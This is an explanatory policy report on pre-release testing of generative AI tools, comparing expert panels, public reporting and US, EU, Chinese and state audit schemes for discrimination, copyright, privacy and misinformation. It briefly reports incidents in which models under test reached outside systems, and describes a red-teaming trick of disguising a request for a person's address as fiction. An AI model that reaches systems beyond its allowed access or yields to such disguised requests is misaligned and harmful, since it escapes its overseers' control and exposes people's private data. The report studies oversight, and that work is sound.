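# Testing Generative AI Tools Before Release: Expert Panels, Public Reporting and Joint Research on Social Harms

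## What is being proposed

Generative AI tools produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. One proposal for governing such tools has three parts. First, a panel of outside experts would test each tool before the public gets it. Second, the developer, meaning the organisation that trains the underlying model or builds the tool and decides on its release, would report regularly on what the tool can and cannot do. Third, developers would work with universities and other outside institutions to study four harms: discrimination, copyright infringement, privacy violations and misinformation.

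The panel would be multi-stakeholder, meaning its members would come from groups with different interests, such as industry, government, universities, civil society and people the tool affects. The hope is that together they would notice more problems than the developer's own staff would.

A hypothetical case shows how expert panels, public reporting and joint research are meant to work together. A developer is about to release a writing assistant, and an employment lawyer on the panel notices that it drafts less enthusiastic references for people with foreign-sounding names. The developer partly corrects the problem and publicly reports how much of it remains, so that employers can decide whether to use the tool for references. To measure the difference the lawyer noticed, a university team works with the developer to create a test using thousands of matched names. The next panel can then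 check another tool for the same fault without having to rediscover it by chance.

Developers already hire testers, publish documents about their models and pay for research, so the proposal is not entirely new, but it is unclear which harms this work covers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that current plans for independent testing bodies concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday ones. A tester can spend weeks checking whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon and never check whether it reproduces chapters of a novel. Much of the case for the proposal therefore depends on whether existing testing covers the four social harms or mainly national security risks.

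### How a model becomes a tool

*Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023) describes how a developer trains a model to generate text. The developer feeds huge quantities of writing, much of it scraped from the internet, into a neural network, a mathematical system that picks up statistical patterns. This continues until the network can predict which word is likely to come next. Further training, called fine-tuning, pushes the model towards particular goals. In one common method, human reviewers rate the model's answers for accuracy or toxicity, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model.

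Many of a model's later problems start in its training data. Barrett and Hendrix warn that bias in the data can affect the model's answers, and that people may be able to get the model to reveal personal information from the data. A model can also retain text or images closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. This matters as much for copyright as for privacy.

Most people never use a model on its own. The developer, or another company that buys access, adds standing instructions, filters that block certain requests or answers, and an interface. The tool is the model with these additions. They can suppress a fault or introduce a new one, so a test that finds no faults in the model does not show that the tool has none. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's model family.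 Users reach Claude through a website, through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model) and inside other firms' products, in several versions and modes. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the access route, version and mode to repair a reported flaw effectively.

How a model is used also matters. The same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check.

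### What "before release" can mean

Pre-release testing, which many writers call pre-deployment testing, is done on a finished or nearly finished tool before people outside the developer and its invited testers can use it. The moment of release can be hard to pinpoint because developers tend to open access gradually. Anthropic, describing its child-safety measures in July 2026, named three typical phases: testing by employees only, early access for selected customers, and then graduated general availability.

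Anthropic's Mythos model shows how hard it can be to classify the middle phase. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that, from April 2026, the company at first limited Mythos to a select group of companies and agencies, which used it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. By 1 July members of the public could use Fable 5, a model that Anthropic describes as having stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the early partners were testers or customers, because they were doing real work with the model. If their access counts as release, a panel would have had to finish before April; otherwise, it could have waited until the summer.

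Harm can also begin before any outsider has access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where tests of public products would not reach them. Training itself matters for copyright and privacy, because by the time it ends the developer has already copied the novels and personal details, and no filter added afterwards can undo that.

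Developers change the model, the instructions and the surrounding software after release, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, even if they were accurate when written. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators review a finding whenever the developer deploys an updated version. On this view, a panel's verdict applies to one version in one setting, and somebody has to decide which updates are large enough to require another panel review.

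Barrett and Hendrix also want monitoring to continue after release, with the possibility of removing a model from the market. A developer can withdraw a tool that runs on its own computers, but not a model whose weights (the numbers set during training) it has published, since anyone may have copied them. The check before release therefore matters far more for such models.

### Tests, attacks and audits

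An evaluation is a defined test of a model or tool that yields a result others can interpret. A tester might give a tool a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often it prefers one name to the other. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it.)

Red teaming is less orderly. Testers try to make a tool fail or cause harm, for instance by disguising a request for a living person's address as a line in a short story. A successful attempt shows that a fault exists, but not how often ordinary users would run into it. A failed attempt may only mean that the tester was not inventive enough.

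An audit checks a tool or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a formal opinion. For example, an auditor might examine whether a developer that promises to delete personal data on request does so. Prompting the tool is of limited use for this, so the auditor needs records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

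Any of these checks can be done by testers who are more or less independent of the developer. In first-party testing, the developer does the work itself, as when Anthropic evaluates its models within its own infrastructure. In second-party testing, the developer hires someone else, as when Anthropic subcontracted firms such as Gryphon Scientific to build tests for its systems. In third-party testing, the testers are independent of the developer, as with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

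The meanings of these labels shift easily. In the policy post that mentions Gryphon Scientific, Anthropic argues for third-party testing and counts hired contractors as third parties, so a reader who sees "third-party tested" on a document may need to check who paid for the testing.

Independent evaluators also depend on developers, which decide who can examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in a survey of earlier research. Researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a tool in good faith.

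### Where the idea comes from

People were already discussing early access for outsiders a few months after ChatGPT appeared. On 31 May 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries had asked to work on generative AI, held an online meeting of experts. The three co-chairs came from IBM, the University of California, Berkeley, and the German labour ministry. The 14 other participants included people from Meta, the digital-rights group Access Now and several universities, so the meeting itself resembled a multi-stakeholder panel.

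The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* summarizes a discussion that covered, among other topics, how governments might control the release of high-impact models. It describes preview use, testing and transparency as fundamental to oversight before deployment. Regulators, researchers, advocacy groups and auditors would get some degree of access, evaluate the model and flag its shortcomings. Speakers also pointed to healthcare, where standards specify what evidence the developer of a digital health product can use to show that it works. A similar standard for AI would move the burden of proof from outside critics to the developer. Speakers also said that testers who can only send requests through an API, with no view of the full model or its data, cannot evaluate the model very independently, which is still a problem.

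The participants wanted different things. Some written contributions warned against bulky regulation and lengthy certification, and some preferred rules for applications to rules for models. Several people thought that enforcement was the main difficulty. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars attributing remarks to a speaker, so readers cannot tell whether the company representatives supported preview access or only heard about it. The OECD published the summary with a notice that the opinions were not necessarily its own. The summary is good evidence that people were discussing the idea in 2023, but only weak evidence that they agreed on it.

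Barrett and Hendrix made a stricter proposal in June 2023. They wanted developers to release generative AI systems only after someone had proved them safe and effective for their intended use, and to disclose their data sources and the tests they run.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

A month later seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Three of the eight, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), resemble the parts of the proposal:

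- The companies promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, drawing on independent experts.
- They promised a public report with every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, and effects on fairness and bias. Developers now usually do this in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests, abilities and limitations.
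- They promised to give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and privacy.

The resemblance is limited because the companies would choose the experts, would report at release rather than at regular intervals, and would not have to involve any outside institution in the research.

The commitments also did not treat the four harms equally. Societal risks "such as bias and discrimination" were one of five areas that red teams were to pay attention to. The other four were weapons, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, and self-replication. Privacy appears under research. The commitments address misinformation only indirectly, through a promise to mark AI-generated sound and images, and they do not mention copyright. The only intellectual property they cover is the companies' own unreleased model weights, which the companies promised to guard.

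The scope was also narrow. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which excluded every tool already on the market. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared each new model with the signing company's own most advanced one, so the commitments also covered new models from firms behind the industry leaders. Apple joined in July 2024.

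The broadcaster PBS noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A year later, the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* reported that companies were doing more red teaming and marking more AI-generated content, but that it was unclear how much of this was due to the commitments.

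Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful count in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. OpenAI scored high overall but did not get the point for reporting limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming had covered all the areas on the list. The research promise was so vague that Wang and colleagues had trouble scoring it, and they gave credit for modest steps. A low score does not prove that a company did nothing, because apart from the public reports, the companies had not promised to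 publish evidence of what they did.

The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. They survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI but have since become less visible. In March 2025, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reported that Anthropic had taken them off its site, although its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still meant to honour its voluntary commitments. In July 2026 Anthropic still described research on discriminatory outputs, but it linked its practices to other pledges, such as the G7's code of conduct. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that leading developers had signed a new voluntary accord at the White House.

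### Questions for any version of the proposal

The 2023 commitments largely let companies decide who tests their tools, what access testers get and who sees the results. Any stronger scheme has to settle these matters. A developer that picks and pays its own testers creates a conflict of interest. Outsiders who can only use a chat window can find biased answers, but will struggle to establish what was in the training data. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers still largely control what testers examine and what the public learns about it.

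Under the 2023 commitments, the company alone would have decided whether to delay a release, even if a panel had discovered a week before the launch that the tool gave out private addresses.

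## Testing schemes already in place and the harms they cover

The 2023 White House commitments included red-teaming for bias and discrimination. Most later American schemes leave these out and concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape their developers' control. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must assess a similar list of dangers, and may add discrimination and privacy if they judge the risk large enough. Only China requires developers to test for all four social harms before launch, and it uses the same test to enforce political censorship.

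| Scheme | Voluntary or compulsory | Who tests | When | Harms covered | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | Voluntary | Government evaluators | Before and after release | National security risks | The developer may improve the product |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Voluntary | Agencies led by the National Security Agency | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Cyber capabilities | No licensing power |
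| White House accord of September 2026 (US) | Voluntary | The company, then an outside auditor | During training and deployment | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended hacking | The company fixes the problem under its board's supervision |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, in committee in September 2026) | Compulsory if passed | Independent auditors | Every year | Catastrophic risks | Corrective action and possible fines |
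| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Compulsory law, voluntary code | The developer and outside evaluators | Before release, with later updates | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation; others at the developer's judgement | Fines, or limits on the model |
| Security assessment (China) | Compulsory | The developer or a hired tester, then officials | Before public launch | Political content and all four social harms | No lawful launch |

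### Government testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's briefing, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI as developers that have given CAISI models to test. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

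These agreements are voluntary, and a poor result has no automatic consequence. CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides whether to improve the product. Specialists from elsewhere in government can join through a task force on AI and national security. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings, which outside experts such as housing lawyers or novelists are unlikely to have the clearance to attend.

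Developers often give evaluators versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. This makes sense if the evaluators want to know the worst a model could do for someone who bypassed its filters. Testing these versions is less useful for social harms, which also depend on the filters and instructions in the finished tool.

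President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave a role in testing models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. It gave agencies led by the NSA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models will meet the threshold, because the criteria are secret.

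A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the original proposal. Taft reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final version had the shorter period.

The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government for early access. In a staged release like that of Mythos, the government could finish its review months before the public got the tool, and the developer could keep changing it in the meantime.

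The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer could still release a model that had proved alarmingly good at hacking. Ropes & Gray expects that companies may come under informal pressure to take part, since voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards. That seems plausible, but the standard would cover cybersecurity, so a writing assistant could pass every NSA test and still draft worse references for people with foreign-sounding names.

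### The framework that nobody outside could read

A framework due by 1 August sets out the details of the voluntary review. Semafor reported that officials had finished it on schedule and were about to brief AI companies, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. The White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. If it is not published, a company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms.

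On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. They accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential. They objected mainly that the government would get first access to powerful models, and with it the power to deny or restrict public access, under rules the public could not examine. They also feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They thought Congress should see it before writing its own law.

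The fear about restricted access is hard to reconcile with the order's ban on licensing, but officials can still pressure companies they have no power to license. Only the framework's text would show how they meant to treat a developer that ignored their advice.

The signatories ranged politically from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity. They included the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is concerned with discrimination, and the National Association of Voice Actors, which is concerned with the copying of people's voices. Such groups would be natural members of a multi-stakeholder panel. In September 2026 they were still asking to read the rules, and their letter did not ask the government to test for anything new.

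### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

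The outside auditor is the nearest thing in the accord to an independent tester, but the auditor examines the company's controls. If a company has no control for discriminatory answers, the auditor has nothing to examine for that harm. The risks Mascellino lists are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it. The last was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems.

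The accord creates no new legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

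Neither journalist's account of this very short document mentions bias or privacy, which companies had promised to research in 2023, so the list of harms has become shorter. But the accord adds an outside check, missing from the 2023 commitments, on whether a company's controls work.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require outside audits twice a year for any developer that had annual revenue above $500 million and had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, who would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. The auditor would judge whether the developer was following its published safety plan and whether the plan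 was good enough.

If an auditor found a weakness, they would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 30 days to tell CAISI what it had done or planned to do. CAISI could refer a case to the Attorney General. Audits would take place on a fixed schedule, so a developer could release a new model shortly after one audit and sell it for months before the next, although CAISI could order an extra audit after a substantial change.

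All this auditing would concern "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades human control.

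The four social harms mostly fall outside this definition. A tool that marked down a million job applicants because of their names would not injure anyone in the sense meant here. A leak of private addresses might lead to violence, but rarely on that scale or by one of the listed routes. Copying books fits none of the three routes well, although "property" includes intangible property and the sums in copyright disputes can be large. Misinformation would count only in unusual cases, such as a model acting by itself to defraud people of more than a billion dollars.

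The draft provides for expert panels, each dealing with one or more catastrophic risks. They would advise CAISI on which auditors to license, but would not test tools themselves. A few of CAISI's 27 proposed duties, such as developing ways to detect and label AI-generated content, come close to addressing the social harms, but none mentions discrimination or copyright.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the audit provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Its duties increase with the size of the developer. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. A "very large" developer,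 with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan was adequate. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at $1 million per violation per day.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe is narrower than the draft's in requiring that the deaths or damage arise from a single incident. Discrimination usually consists of many small decisions, none of which would qualify. The bill also excludes risks from information that anyone can find elsewhere in much the same form, which would leave out much ordinary misinformation.

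LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it was still in committee in early September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session on it that month. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add wording on the containment of models, which would strengthen the part of the bill that is already strongest.

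### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, describes the law as a set of transparency, safety and compliance rules for developers of advanced systems. Unlike the September accord, the act makes audits a legal duty, but it is aimed at the safety of frontier models rather than a particular tool's effects on job applicants or authors.

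The law may not last in its present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would override state laws on AI development for three years and replace the frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York with federal rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft could displace those states' laws. The FRONTIER Act has the same general aim. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office describes it as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

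California comes closer to covering social harms through its purchasing rules. Fox-Sowell reports that the state passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026 and also requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks that include bias and civil rights violations. The contract requirement gives developers a commercial reason to look for discrimination before a sale, but it does not apply to those that do not sell to the state.

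### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", including through adversarial testing, which is close to red teaming. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Obernolte-Trahan draft. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the law by other means.

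Signatories promise to assess a model before they put it on the European market, using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A developer may go without independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it means a developer need not delay a release when evaluators are scarce.

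Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Manipulation overlaps with misinformation because it includes deliberate attempts to distort what large numbers of people believe, but it excludes simple errors, such as a chatbot getting a date or a medical dose wrong.

Developers must also ask whether their models create other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to non-discrimination and privacy. One developer could decide that biased references are a systemic risk and pay outsiders to measure them, while another could consider the effect too small or too ordinary to count. The code covers copyright in a separate chapter, so the safety evaluations don't include it.

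The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need a certificate before launch, so these powers are likely to matter most once people are using the tool.

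### China

In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration before a developer opens a generative AI service to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators read this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The developer can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and officials then review the results. A service that fails cannot lawfully launch, whereas the voluntary American schemes give the government no power to block a release.

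The method comes from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 and which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values"
- nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health
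- five commercial violations, among them infringement of intellectual property
- seven violations of personal rights, including privacy
- two kinds of inaccuracy or unreliability, which matter most in sensitive uses such as medical advice

The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each other risk. Human reviewers then check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable.

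The pass mark applies to the whole sample, so a service can do very badly on a single harm and still pass. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions and only the minimum 20 concern intellectual property, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A service could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point. Discrimination counts for more, since its nine categories need at least 450 questions, or about 225 in the draw. A service that failed half of these would miss the pass mark even if it answered every other question correctly.

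The reviewers also judge answers one at a time. This would catch a tool that insulted an ethnic group but would probably miss the writing assistant with the biased references, because each reference might look acceptable until someone compared it with another.

Censorship affects both the questions and the scoring. The political group includes subversion of state power and damage to the country's image, alongside terrorism and violence. It also includes "false and harmful information", so one form of misinformation is treated as a political offence. A separate part of the assessment requires the service to refuse at least 95% of the questions the developer has marked for refusal. A tool could therefore score higher by refusing to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 than by describing them accurately. To stop developers from passing by blocking every sensitive subject, the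 document also requires a bank of questions that the service should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The service may refuse no more than 5% of these.

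## Who sits on the panel and what makes it independent

Chinese developers may run the compulsory assessment themselves, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor. Supporters of an outside, mixed panel want something stricter. Their case has three premises:

1. Developers cannot credibly grade their own tools.
2. People from affected groups and professions notice failures that engineers miss.
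3. A panel can stay independent while depending on developers for access or pay.

The case for an independent panel depends on three conditions. Developers must be unable to grade their own tools credibly, or nobody would need a panel. Outsiders must notice problems that developers miss, or a firm of software testers would do just as well. Panel members must not soften their reports to keep their access, or the public would in effect be reading the developer's own assessment.

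### Can developers grade their own tools?

American Airlines began using a simple booking program in the 1960s and extended it to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit then found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, quotes American's president, who called the preference "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system".

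More internal testing would not have helped, because the company already knew what the program did and liked it. Some faults in generative AI tools may be similar. A filter that stops a tool from reproducing song lyrics disappoints customers who want them, and an employee who recommends the filter has to persuade the people responsible for keeping those customers.

A company can produce an honest finding against itself. In 2020 Twitter introduced a tool that cropped pictures automatically, and users noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men. Twitter later confirmed this, but only after users had spotted the problem. Someone reading a developer's system card usually cannot tell a searching test from a lenient one, so developers' tests of their own tools are less credible than independent tests. That does not mean developers test badly. They know their tools best,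 and any panel would need their help.

Some developers now accept outside testing for certain risks. In 2024 Anthropic wanted industry, government and universities to experiment with third-party testing before anyone settled the rules. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing powerful models to aircraft and calling for compulsory tests by a qualified third party, with the power to block a release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. His plan would not require outside checks for discrimination, copyright infringement, privacy violations or misinformation.

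### What do outsiders notice?

Twitter's users found the cropping fault without special access, by using the tool and comparing the results. Supporters of a mixed panel hope its members will find faults this way before release.

A second case from the Assembly committee's analysis fits the premise less well. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, was harsher on Black people than on white people, even after allowing for earlier crimes, age and gender. These outsiders found the problem by analysing data, which required independence and records. It is not clear that belonging to an affected group would have helped them.

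Local knowledge matters more when the test itself depends on it. In 2025 the international network of government AI safety institutes ran a joint test of AI agents, tools that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. Engineers who did not speak Kiswahili could hardly have judged whether a fraudulent message in it was convincing. Similarly, a test for discrimination built on American surnames would not show whether a tool marks down Indian applicants whose surnames suggest a low caste.

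Who sits on the panel can also affect how it judges the same answer. One tester may take a joke about an accent as harmless and another as an insult. If all the testers share a background, the developer gets that background's standard, perhaps without realising it. Adding one person from another background only partly solves this, since nobody can speak for every immigrant or every disabled person. A panel is better suited to noticing a possible harm than to measuring how many people would object to it, which takes a much larger group of raters.

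These cases make the premise plausible, but they are all successes, and the faults that outsiders also missed are forgotten. A fairer test would give a mixed panel and an equally large team of engineers the same unreleased tool and the same amount of time, then compare what they found. If the engineers found nearly everything the panel did, the extra cost of a mixed panel would be hard to justify.

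### What does independence require?

Kenya's part in the joint test also shows that a group can contribute a lot without having much control. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, including the main testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes "design authority", which means deciding what to test and how, from "infrastructure authority", which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. The researchers examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of all ten institutes in the network's three published joint tests. In the African projects, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority were never more than partially independent.

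That finding is partly built into the method. The researchers count evaluators as independent only if they can do four things:

- choose what to test without the provider's approval
- publish without restriction
- continue testing as new models come out
- attack a model without risking their access

Anyone who relies on a developer's goodwill for access will fall well short of such a definition, even if their reports are honest. Still, the four requirements are a good checklist for a panel. A panel might be free to publish a damning report, but the developer might then never give it another tool to test.

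Access has to be good enough as well as secure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get limited access to the model, little information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The European Union's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that the code does expect developers of the riskiest models to let outside evaluators test those models free of charge. Even then, somebody still has to pay the evaluators for their time.

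Evaluators also need to keep some things from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' results are hard to trust when the evaluators lack privacy. If a panel tests for biased references through the developer's ordinary connection, the developer can see every name the panel uses and could adjust the tool to treat only those names equally. Even an honest developer would struggle to prove that it had not done so.

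### Four ways to organise outside testing

Testing arrangements differ mainly in who holds power over the testers. A developer can invite experts or hire a private verification body that the state has approved. A government institute can also do the testing. In a fourth arrangement, called embedding, evaluators work inside the company during development with much the same access as employees.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can dismiss |
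|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts invited by the company | The company | Usually the company | The experts, as far as their contract allows | The company, by not inviting them back |
| Government institute | The government hires the staff, but under a voluntary scheme the developer decides whether to take part | Taxpayers | The institute, subject to secrecy rules and its agreement with the developer | The government; the developer can also leave a voluntary scheme |
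| Verification body under California's new laws | The developer, from bodies the state has approved | The developer, at market rates | No duty to publish findings; the report goes to the developer | The developer, by hiring someone else; the state can withdraw approval |
| Embedded evaluators | No general rule yet, but the company has to let them in | No general rule yet | No general rule yet | The company, unless a law protects their access |

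In every row of the table, the developer can get rid of the testers, if only by declining to use them again. The government institute is the best protected against commercial pressure because the companies it examines do not pay its salaries. Its weakness is that the government sets its priorities. CAISI, the American testing body, concentrates on national security, so its independence from OpenAI does not help with other harms, such as a model reciting a novelist's book.

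Company invitations are the most flexible way to choose a panel. A developer can bring in a novelist, an employment lawyer and a Kiswahili speaker next week without waiting for a legislature to act, but it can also leave them out next time.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state specially designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

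SB 813 is voluntary. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit before releasing a tool. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. However, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an organisation, so there may be no designated organisations in the law's first year.

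The law allows a verification organisation to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company cannot control the organisation's conclusions. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the organisation can still hope for another contract the next year, which could be worth more than the bonus.

Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The report does not have to include findings on particular tools, so an employer could read it and still not know whether a writing assistant had failed a test for biased references.

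CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the substantial changes made to the bill before it reached the governor. Under an early version, the attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models. If the developer of a certified model was sued over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but is not conclusive.

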